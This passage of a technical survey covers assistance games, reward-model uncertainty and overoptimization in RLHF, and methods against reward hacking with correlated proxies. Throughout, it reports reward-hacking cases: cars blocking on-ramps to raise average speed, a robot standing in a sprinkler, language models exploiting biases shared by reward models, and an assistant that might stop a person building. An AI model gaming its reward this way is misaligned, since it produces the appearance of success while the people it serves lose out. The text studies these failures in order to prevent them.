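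Checking the robot's model of the person before trusting it has a similar weakness. Suppose a robot treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action, and always performs the bad one. Whenever the person chooses the good one, the robot sees the action it predicted. Its predictions are therefore perfect, so it passes the check and then does the wrong thing indefinitely.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and thinks the assistance-game framework could feasibly describe such a system. This seems better than relying on a broad prior alone, because although a broad prior can include many rewards, a program that could represent every possible mistake in its own code would be impossible to run.

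An agent can also do harm by assuming that people already know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which options gave the most reward. An assistant with the right model of how they learned lowered regret for most of them, but one that assumed they already knew could leave them worse off than if they had no help.

### Building houses in Minecraft

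For years, researchers had solved only assistance games with about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a world based on Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten block types, including air. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

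Laidlaw and colleagues relied on a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues, which says that once the person's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant is a single-agent POMDP. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the best version built only about 7% of the house. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing.

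Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks gave it a clearer signal, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward removes this incentive.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. It separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. One output of its neural network estimates which block belongs at each position, and another predicts the person's next action. A search program uses both to simulate possible futures and choose an action. Two more outputs help guide the search by suggesting actions and estimating how well things will go.

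The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Models of a nearly optimal builder, like those most methods in this field assume, predicted people's actions poorly. After three minutes, one of these models had finished 79% of the house, compared with 25% for real people. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results from a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded in 18 building sessions. It had finished 26% after three minutes.

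They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation. One predicted what the builder would do next, like an autocomplete program. The other received further training, called supervised fine-tuning, on recordings of an expert human assistant. The first two columns of results come from tests with the simulated person, and the ratings, out of 5, come from real participants.

| Assistant | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rating |
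|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

In the human study, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the others.

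These results show that an assistance game can work with an enormous number of goals, but they are weaker evidence that AssistanceZero did better because it was uncertain about the goal. The fine-tuned assistant learned by imitating the human expert in only nine sessions, and its training never rewarded it for finishing a house. AssistanceZero practised with the simulated person and was rewarded for the outcome. A fairer test would give a second assistant the same practice and search program, but only a single best guess at the plan.

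Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies commonly use to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning covers only the first stage of RLHF. RLHF usually compares single responses, which is difficult in Minecraft because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up.

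### Clarifying questions from language models

A chatbot faces the same choice between acting and asking. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to tidy some code, and there is a 70% chance that she wants to keep an old function; otherwise she wants it removed. A correct guess saves her 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 20, and answering a question takes her one minute. Guessing that she wants to keep it saves 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 minute on average, while asking first saves 9. The assistant should ask unless it is at least about 97% sure of what she wants.

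Training can easily teach the agent to guess instead of asking what the person wants. A question saves no time by itself, so if raters score only the next reply by how much of the task it completes, a guess will score higher. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single replies that raters score highly.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training a language model in an assistance game instead, but leave this to future work. The user's and assistant's messages would be the actions, and a description of the user's task would replace the house plan. A second language model would play the user, and a third would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so that the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user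 hadn't noticed.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained a program to decide when a language-model agent should request help on a limited budget. A stronger model or more computing time, the help in this case, is useful when the agent knows the goal but can't reach it. Neither would tell the agent whether the programmer wants to keep the old function. To find that out, the agent has to recognize that its uncertainty is about what she wants and that it should ask her.

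## Does reward uncertainty help in training language models?

Developers who use RLHF usually train a language model on a single fitted reward. They train a neural network, called a reward model, to score answers the way people would, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Several research groups have tried to measure the uncertainty in these scores and to train the language model more cautiously where that uncertainty is high.

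### Fitting a reward model and optimizing it

People compare two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x. The reward model r scores both, and the Bradley-Terry model, which Bayesian REX applied to pairs of Atari games, turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person prefers y₁. With β at 1, an answer that scores 3 should beat one that scores 1 in 88% of comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

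The language model then learns to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π gives. It is zero while the two models are identical and grows as they drift apart. The KL coefficient τ, which many papers write as β, sets the price of drifting. The policy that maximizes this objective is

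π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ)

At τ = 1, one extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. At τ = 0.5, it makes the answer 7.4 times as likely, so errors in the reward also have more influence.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The language model generates n answers without further training, and a program returns the one with the highest score.

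### How the score and real quality part ways

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing a language model too far against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, an effect they called overoptimization.

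With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, this happens at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

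Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score. Raising τ did not, because the penalty only stopped the language model earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings. Methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, don't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods' results well.

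Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise with the same spread as the gold score. On average, half of any apparent gain is then real, so the language model improves less than the proxy indicates but never gets worse. A falling gold score therefore requires either a different kind of noise or systematic errors that optimization can exploit. This matters because combining several reward models removes errors that differ between them but keeps the ones they share.

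### Ways of measuring the uncertainty

The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and measure how much they disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, which gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

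Ensembles take extra memory and computing time, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gave as a reason to look for lighter methods. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced both by giving each member its own final layer on top of one shared network. However, the members then share any errors that come from that network.

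A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. It treats the final layer's weights as uncertain and the earlier layers as fixed, much as Bayesian REX did with its 64 features. If φ is an answer's feature vector and the posterior over the weights is Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ, the score has mean m·φ and variance φᵀΣφ. The variance is large when the comparisons gave little information about the answer's combination of features.

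A third approach trains the network to output a distribution of scores, for example as quantiles. This suits answers that divide people. If half of the raters love a joke and half hate it, an average score describes neither group. But the spread caused by such disagreement doesn't shrink with more data, and it can be wide even where the reward model accurately predicts what people think.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared methods for estimating reward uncertainty under the same conditions and found that the best one varied from case to case. It evaluated only the estimates and didn't use them to train language models, so a method that did well in the comparison may not produce a better chatbot.

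### Turning many scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to get it from an ensemble of reward models: the mean of their scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the minimum separately for each answer resembles the version of worst-case planning that picks a new worst reward at every step.

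As in worst-case planning, the scores need a common zero, but the comparisons don't determine where zero lies for each prompt. To set one, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are versions of one formula. Suppose an answer gets score rᵢ with probability pᵢ. In an ensemble of five, each model has a probability of one fifth. An imaginary opponent may replace these probabilities with others, qᵢ, to make the answer look bad, but has to pay for the change. The effective reward r̃ is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

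r̃ = min over q of [Σ qᵢrᵢ + τ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)]

The second sum is the KL divergence from p to the opponent's version. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero, with a multiplier m to keep the probabilities adding up to one:

rᵢ + τ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + τ + m = 0

Solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ)

The opponent therefore shifts probability towards low scores. It follows that τ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −rᵢ − τ log Z. Putting this into the expression for r̃ cancels the scores and leaves −τ log Z, which is

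r̃ = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

When τ is very large, any change is too expensive for the opponent and r̃ is the mean. As τ approaches zero, changes become free and r̃ approaches the minimum. Expanding the logarithm for values in between gives

r̃ = mean − variance/(2τ) + smaller terms for skew and extremes

For a bell curve the extra terms vanish, so the variance penalty is exact. For other distributions it is a shortcut.

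Suppose five reward models score an answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. The mean is 2 and the minimum is −2. At τ = 1, the average of exp(−r) is (4e⁻³ + e²)/5 = 1.518, so the effective reward is −log 1.518 = −0.42. The opponent puts 97% of the probability on the model that gave −2. The squared deviations add up to 20, so the sample variance is 20/4 = 5 and the shortcut gives 2 − 5/2 = −0.5.

| τ | Exact effective reward | Gaussian shortcut |
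|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −3.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −23.00 |

At τ = 0.5 the shortcut already gives a score below those of all five models, which no weighted average of them could do. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles, because there are too few models to estimate the extra terms. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. A simple fix would be to stop the shortcut from going below the lowest model's score.

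These differences affect which answers a language model learns to give. Suppose all five reward models give a second answer a score of 1. Under the mean, the first answer scores 2, and training at τ = 1 multiplies its odds against the second by 2.7. Under the exact effective reward, the first answer scores −0.42, and training cuts those odds to about a quarter of what they were. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the fifth model's low score reflects a real fault in the first answer or the model was badly trained.

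The caution comes from the imaginary opponent. Hahami and colleagues also derived the effective reward without an opponent, by treating exp(r/τ) as proportional to the chance that an answer is the best and averaging over the uncertain score. The result is +τ log E[exp(r/τ)], which is 2.78 in the example, higher than the mean. Uncertainty about an answer's score would therefore, on its own, make the answer more attractive. Someone has to choose to make training pessimistic, just as someone has to give Alice's robot a cautious planning rule.

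Hahami and colleagues use the same τ for the opponent and for the penalty on drifting from the starting model, though they say the two need not be equal. Using one value leaves one fewer setting to choose, but a developer who lowers τ to let the language model change more will also make it more pessimistic. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether its formula trains better models than the older rules.

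### What the first ensemble experiments found

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-standard experiment with ensembles of five reward models. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the main reward models had 44 million each. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. In half of the tests, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

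With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when some labels were flipped. There was no overoptimization when the ensemble used its members' minimum score or a variance penalty. Using the mean led to overoptimization with flipped labels, since one badly mistaken member can raise the mean.

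Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also took a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, that barely lowered performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the language model then improved much less.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For the largest size on a summarization task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement by leading the language model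 to unfamiliar answers.

Ensembles again beat single reward models, and they worked better when their members differed in pretraining, not just in fine-tuning. Taking the minimum score did worse than the other rules for combining scores, which Hahami and colleagues attribute to the rule discarding all but one score.

But the ensembles didn't stop the language models from exploiting errors that all members shared. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused a formulaic layout. In one case, every member gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

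Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so different reward models could make different mistakes about them. But human raters have habits, and if they tend to prefer longer answers, every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as an ensemble grows, training converges to the best policy for the members' average reward. This is the policy people want if the members are unbiased, but if they share a bias, a larger ensemble only leads more reliably to the biased policy.

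### Adjusting training to the uncertainty

The newer methods differ in where they apply caution. Banerjee and colleagues leave the scores alone and multiply each answer's KL penalty by the variance of its score. Their optimal policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/(τσ²(x, y)))

When the variance σ² is large, the last factor is close to 1, so a high but uncertain score has little effect. The experiment used 80 language models trained with this method and 80 trained with ordinary PPO in each setting, and measured how often training made a model worse.

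| Language model | Source of scores | Worse after ordinary PPO | Worse after variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |

The average reward was statistically the same for both methods, so the gain was in consistency. For GPT-2, a separate, larger reward model supplied the true reward. In the other rows, Gemini gave each answer a range of scores, and the midpoint served as the true reward. The reward in those tests was therefore right on average by construction, so they could not reveal an error shared by all judges. Multiplying the penalty by the variance changes its overall strength, so a uniform penalty of the same average strength would have been a useful comparison.

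*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies caution to policies after they are trained. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs no separate reward model because the formula for the optimal policy can be rearranged to give the reward, up to a constant, as τ log(π/π_ref). The paper's method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. It then assigns each answer the lowest probability it has under any of the policies, with a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results.

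Suppose one policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. Averaging the two would make A the favourite at 40%. PEPO, leaving aside the correction, takes the minimum for each answer (10%, 30% and 0%) and rescales, which gives A 25% and B 75%. It favours B because both policies give B a reasonable probability.

Barla and colleagues used AlpacaEval2, a GPT-4-era benchmark, to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's. With DPO, this win rate rose for a few rounds of training and then dropped, while with PEPO it levelled off. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's best win rate was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization. For Mistral-7B, PEPO's best was 87.2%, compared with 82.8% and 72.4% for the other two.

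Two or three policies were enough, and in two of the models adding more made the results worse because each policy learned from less data. Barla and colleagues also proved that PEPO needs the data to cover only the answers a good policy would give, instead of every possible answer. The proof applies to finite tables of prompts and answers, and the required amount of data grows exponentially with the range of the reward. Because PEPO does not produce a single trained model, all the policies have to run whenever it answers. This makes it slower to use and unsuitable as an intermediate stage of training.

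### Changing what the reward model learns

Other methods are designed to keep misleading features out of the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a short random code before scoring it. Training favours codes that predict which answer people preferred and penalizes any other information about the answer. InfoRM is meant to discard details such as length when they don't help to predict preferences.

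Answers that exploited the reward tended to have codes far from those of the starting model's answers. Miao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for this distance from the reward, measuring it relative to how much the starting model's codes normally vary in each direction. They proved that this amounts to a form of pessimism. Because the penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, not on disagreement between reward models, it could catch an error shared by every member of an ensemble, provided the error leads to unusual answers. It can also penalize a good answer for being unfamiliar, just as worst-case planning kept the robot away from the gold.

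GPT-4 compared the resulting models on several sets of prompts. On the AlpacaFarm set with Llama2-7B, InfoRM with the distance penalty had these results:

| Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 56.0% | 11.5% |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 45.5% | 17.4% |
| Ensemble, mean | 43.8% | 18.4% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 38.1% | 21.8% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 41.2% | 19.2% |

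InfoRM without the distance penalty did not always win. On prompts about harmful requests with Qwen2.5-7B, it won 29.7% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. The rest were ties. GPT-4 judged the comparisons and also labelled which answers exploited the reward, so any blind spot it has would affect both parts of the evidence.

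Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from many factors that can't be negative. Each factor has an activation θₖ that depends on the answer and a global weight Φₖ, and the reward is the sum of θₖ × Φₖ. Both the activations and the weights have probability distributions, with priors that push most of them towards zero. A factor that reflects length may be active in an answer and still add almost nothing to the reward if its global weight is close to zero.

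A small reward model, based on Gemma 2B, was trained on 40,000 comparisons. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, was 72.5%, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary reward model, 65.2% for an ensemble and 71.2% for InfoRM. On a test where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. A strong reward model with 8 billion parameters improved much less, from 93.1% to 93.6%.

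The results for language models trained on this reward are mixed. A tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat the untuned version in 50% of comparisons and lost 22%, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Two human experts, who compared 50 pairs of answers, preferred the tuned model 51% of the time and the untuned one 31%. Its average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, almost entirely because of two question-answering tests. For a second Llama model, the average hardly moved, from 62.1% to 62.3%, and four of the five rival methods did better. (The paper prints lower starting averages, 62.8% and 55.7%, which don't match the individual scores it lists.)

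These tests also don't show how much the uncertainty itself contributed. A reward model that keeps a single value for each factor but still pushes most of those values to zero might resist length bias just as well.

Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) treats these scores as uncertain evidence and adjusts the resulting belief conservatively. On benchmarks that combine text with images, this improved both the predicted rewards and the gains from using more computing time on each problem.

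### When uncertainty doesn't track error

All these methods work only if the reward is less certain where it is wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes this an explicit assumption: the average size of the error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. The method divides an action's estimated value μ by a number that grows with two kinds of disagreement, one between value estimates and one between annotators:

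adjusted value = μ / (1 + c₁σ_model + c₂σ_annotators)

Singha tested it on grids and simulated walking robots with artificial annotators, not on language models. On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, visits to the traps fell by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. The average reward fell from about 166 to 1.23. Most of that drop was intended, because the higher average included points from the traps. But reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so with such a low average it is unclear how often the cautious agent reached it.

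Division also raises values below zero. An action worth −10 for certain keeps that value, while an uncertain action worth −12 has an adjusted value of −6 if the divisor is 2. The agent would choose the action that is both worse and less certain. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the adjusted value covers only positive values.

The assumption can fail completely, as Alice's lava problem shows. Suppose five programs each fit a reward to her demonstrations, which leave the lava weight at its starting value. If all five start it at zero, they all give the lava path a score of −1. The variance is then zero, and a robot that maximizes the mean, the minimum or the effective reward crosses the lava. If the programs start with random lava weights, they will disagree, but the disagreement comes from the starting weights, not Alice's demonstrations, so the ensemble acts as a prior that nobody chose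 deliberately.

Reward models for language usually start from the same pretrained network, which is closer to the case where all five weights start at zero. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues found more useful disagreement among models from separate pretraining runs.

Inverse reward design leaves the reward uncertain for anything that couldn't have affected the designer's choice of reward function. For a language model, the equivalent would be to leave the reward uncertain for anything the raters couldn't have noticed.

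Suppose raters compare computer programs by reading them, without running them, and prefer the tidy ones. Every reward model in an ensemble may give a high score to a tidy program that deletes the user's backups. Another 100,000 such comparisons would make the reward models agree more closely. If a posterior included one reward for tidy code and another for tidy code that is also safe to run, it would keep both, because the raters' choices would be equally likely under either. To build that posterior, developers would need to know how the raters had worked, and someone would have to think of safety as a feature.

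## Can a proxy be used safely without listing possible rewards?

Some methods need no list of features or possible rewards. They start from a reference policy, a known and acceptable way of behaving, and assume that the proxy tracks the true reward in the situations this policy leads to. The agent then tries to raise its proxy score without straying far from those situations.

### Proxies that work until an agent optimizes them

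In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turned this assumption into a definition of reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that never made sense, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. A correlated proxy can still be wrong by any amount about states that the reference policy never visits. The requirement is much looser than the definition of an "unhackable" proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Laidlaw and colleagues consider that definition too strict because only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it.

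In one example, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy, which works well for ordinary human driving. But cars trained on the proxy block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

The lava problem, in which Alice wants R2 but wrote R1, also fits the definition. Suppose the test garden has a second, longer detour that crosses ten dirt squares, and Alice's old robot serves as the reference policy. The old robot crosses the lava by mistake once in a hundred trips and otherwise takes the two detours equally often.

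| Path | Share of old robot's trips | Proxy (R1) | True reward (R2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 1% | −1 | −11 |
| Short detour | 49.5% | −6 | −6 |
| Long detour | 49.5% | −10 | −10 |

The correlation is 0.88, because the two rewards agree on 99% of trips. A new robot that optimizes R1 crosses the lava every time, and its true score is −11, while the old robot averages −8.03.

### Why the penalty applies to states

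The theory is simplest in standardized units. Subtract the reference policy's average from each reward and divide by the standard deviation under that policy, so that a gain of 1 means one standard deviation better than the reference. If a new policy's proxy gain is g, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved. It compares the share of time, with later visits discounted, that each policy spends in each state taking each action:

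χ² = Σ (new share − reference share)² / reference share

The guarantee weakens as χ² grows because a high correlation limits the disagreement between the two rewards only on average over what the reference policy does. Large disagreements can therefore occur only in places that policy rarely visits, and spending much time there makes χ² large. For the lava path, g is 3.29 and χ² is 99, so the lower bound on the true gain is −1.53. For the short detour, g is only 0.92 but χ² is 1.02, so the true gain is at least 0.50. A robot that picks the path with the higher lower bound takes the detour.

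RLHF usually penalizes the KL divergence between the two policies' actions instead, but small differences in action can add up over a long task. Suppose the reference policy steps left or right with equal odds and a new policy steps right 55% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.005 per step, but after 1,000 steps the new policy is on average 100 squares to the right, more than three standard deviations from the reference policy's average position. Similarly, in a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lower insulin doses took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

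Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for almost any penalty on how much a policy's action probabilities differ from the reference policy's, there is an environment where the penalized objective improves while the true reward falls below the reference policy's. A chatbot that gives a single answer is an exception. Its answer doesn't affect which prompt it sees, so penalizing actions is the same as penalizing states and actions together. This equivalence doesn't hold for language-model agents that work over many steps.

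χ² divergence also penalizes visits to states that are rare under the reference policy more heavily than KL divergence does. If a new policy spends 20% of its time in a state that the reference policy visits 1% of the time, that state adds about 3.6 to the χ² divergence and 0.6 to the KL divergence. If the reference policy visits it only 0.01% of the time, it adds about 400 to the χ² divergence but only 1.5 to the KL divergence, which a high proxy reward could easily outweigh.

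Nobody can compute these shares exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, as AIRL does, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and convert its output into a penalty on the reward. They tested this method, ORPO, on the traffic problem and four others. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. In the glucose simulation, it counts the price of insulin instead of the patient's health. In the chatbot test, the proxy is a small reward model, and a larger one supplies the true reward. In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

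The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
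| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalizing states clearly helped in the glucose and pandemic simulations, where penalizing actions prevented reward hacking but gave essentially no improvement over the reference policy. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. A KL penalty on states alone had the best pandemic result of any penalty, at −10.24, and the chatbot's gain of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a designer can't do in practice.

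### Planning for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) replaces the bound with an exact worst case. The agent considers every true reward whose correlation with the proxy is r, and maximizes its score under the worst of them. This is worst-case planning over a set of rewards defined by a single number, r, instead of a posterior.

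In standardized units, each of these true rewards equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The proxy part contributes r × g to the true gain. The new policy has moved a distance of √χ² from the reference, and g is the part of that movement in the proxy's direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the rest of the movement has length √(χ² − g²). In the worst case, the remainder points in exactly the opposite direction, so

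guaranteed true gain = r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With r = 0.7 and a proxy gain of 2, the guarantee depends on the distance as follows:

| χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|
| 4 (the least possible for this proxy gain) | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 7.84 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.20 |
| 20 | −1.46 |

At a distance of 5, for example, the calculation is 0.7 × 2 − 0.714 × √1 = 0.69. The same proxy score can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on how far the policy moved to get it.

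At χ² = 5, the earlier bound gives a lower guarantee, 0.58, but both formulas reach zero at χ² = g²/(1 − r²), which is 7.84 here. They therefore certify the same policies as improvements on the reference. The newer formula gives a more accurate guarantee, which can change which of those policies the agent prefers.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments and trained the discriminator more thoroughly. In standardized units, the worst-case score in traffic rose from about −19,600 with ORPO to −268 with their method, and in the pandemic simulation it rose from −5.3 million to −63. These figures leave out paths through states that the reference policy never visited, where the worst case has no limit. The max-min policies earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five environments, although ORPO earned even more in traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot test.

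However, the guaranteed gain was negative in every environment. An agent that copied the reference policy would have g = 0 and χ² = 0, for a guaranteed gain of zero, so it would have scored higher than every trained policy on the training objective. Training evidently fell far short of the best solution, perhaps because χ² is so hard to estimate. The good true rewards are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

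The results also depended heavily on r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four of the environments. In 23 of the 36 cases, the resulting policy earned less true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by the definition above. In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 improved on the reference policy. Low values often produced some of the worst policies, even though they should make the agent more cautious.

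The only positive guarantees came from a second version, which still requires a list of features because it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known ones. Its guaranteed gain was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation, as long as the proxy's features were the right ones. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the guaranteed gain with the features of the actual true reward, one of which the proxy lacked, it fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic simulation.

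### A capable optimizer with a fixed proxy

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied what happens without any restraint. In their model, a true reward rates each outcome between −1 and 1. The designer conveys some information about this reward, and a program uses it to build a proxy. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is "consequentialist" in that it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. It also stays fixed and contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals.

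The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is a policy chosen without any information, which is useless but harmless, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward, which could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold V between these two baselines.

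The main theorem says that, to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

D / p bits of information about the true reward.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where that average is highest. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v. The value v is the average true reward from maximizing the best reward chosen without information, plus half its standard deviation.

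The proof is easiest to follow if the outcomes fall into a billion groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so in nearly every group, the outcome the proxy ranks highest has to be safe. Each group requires its own information, and the amounts add together.

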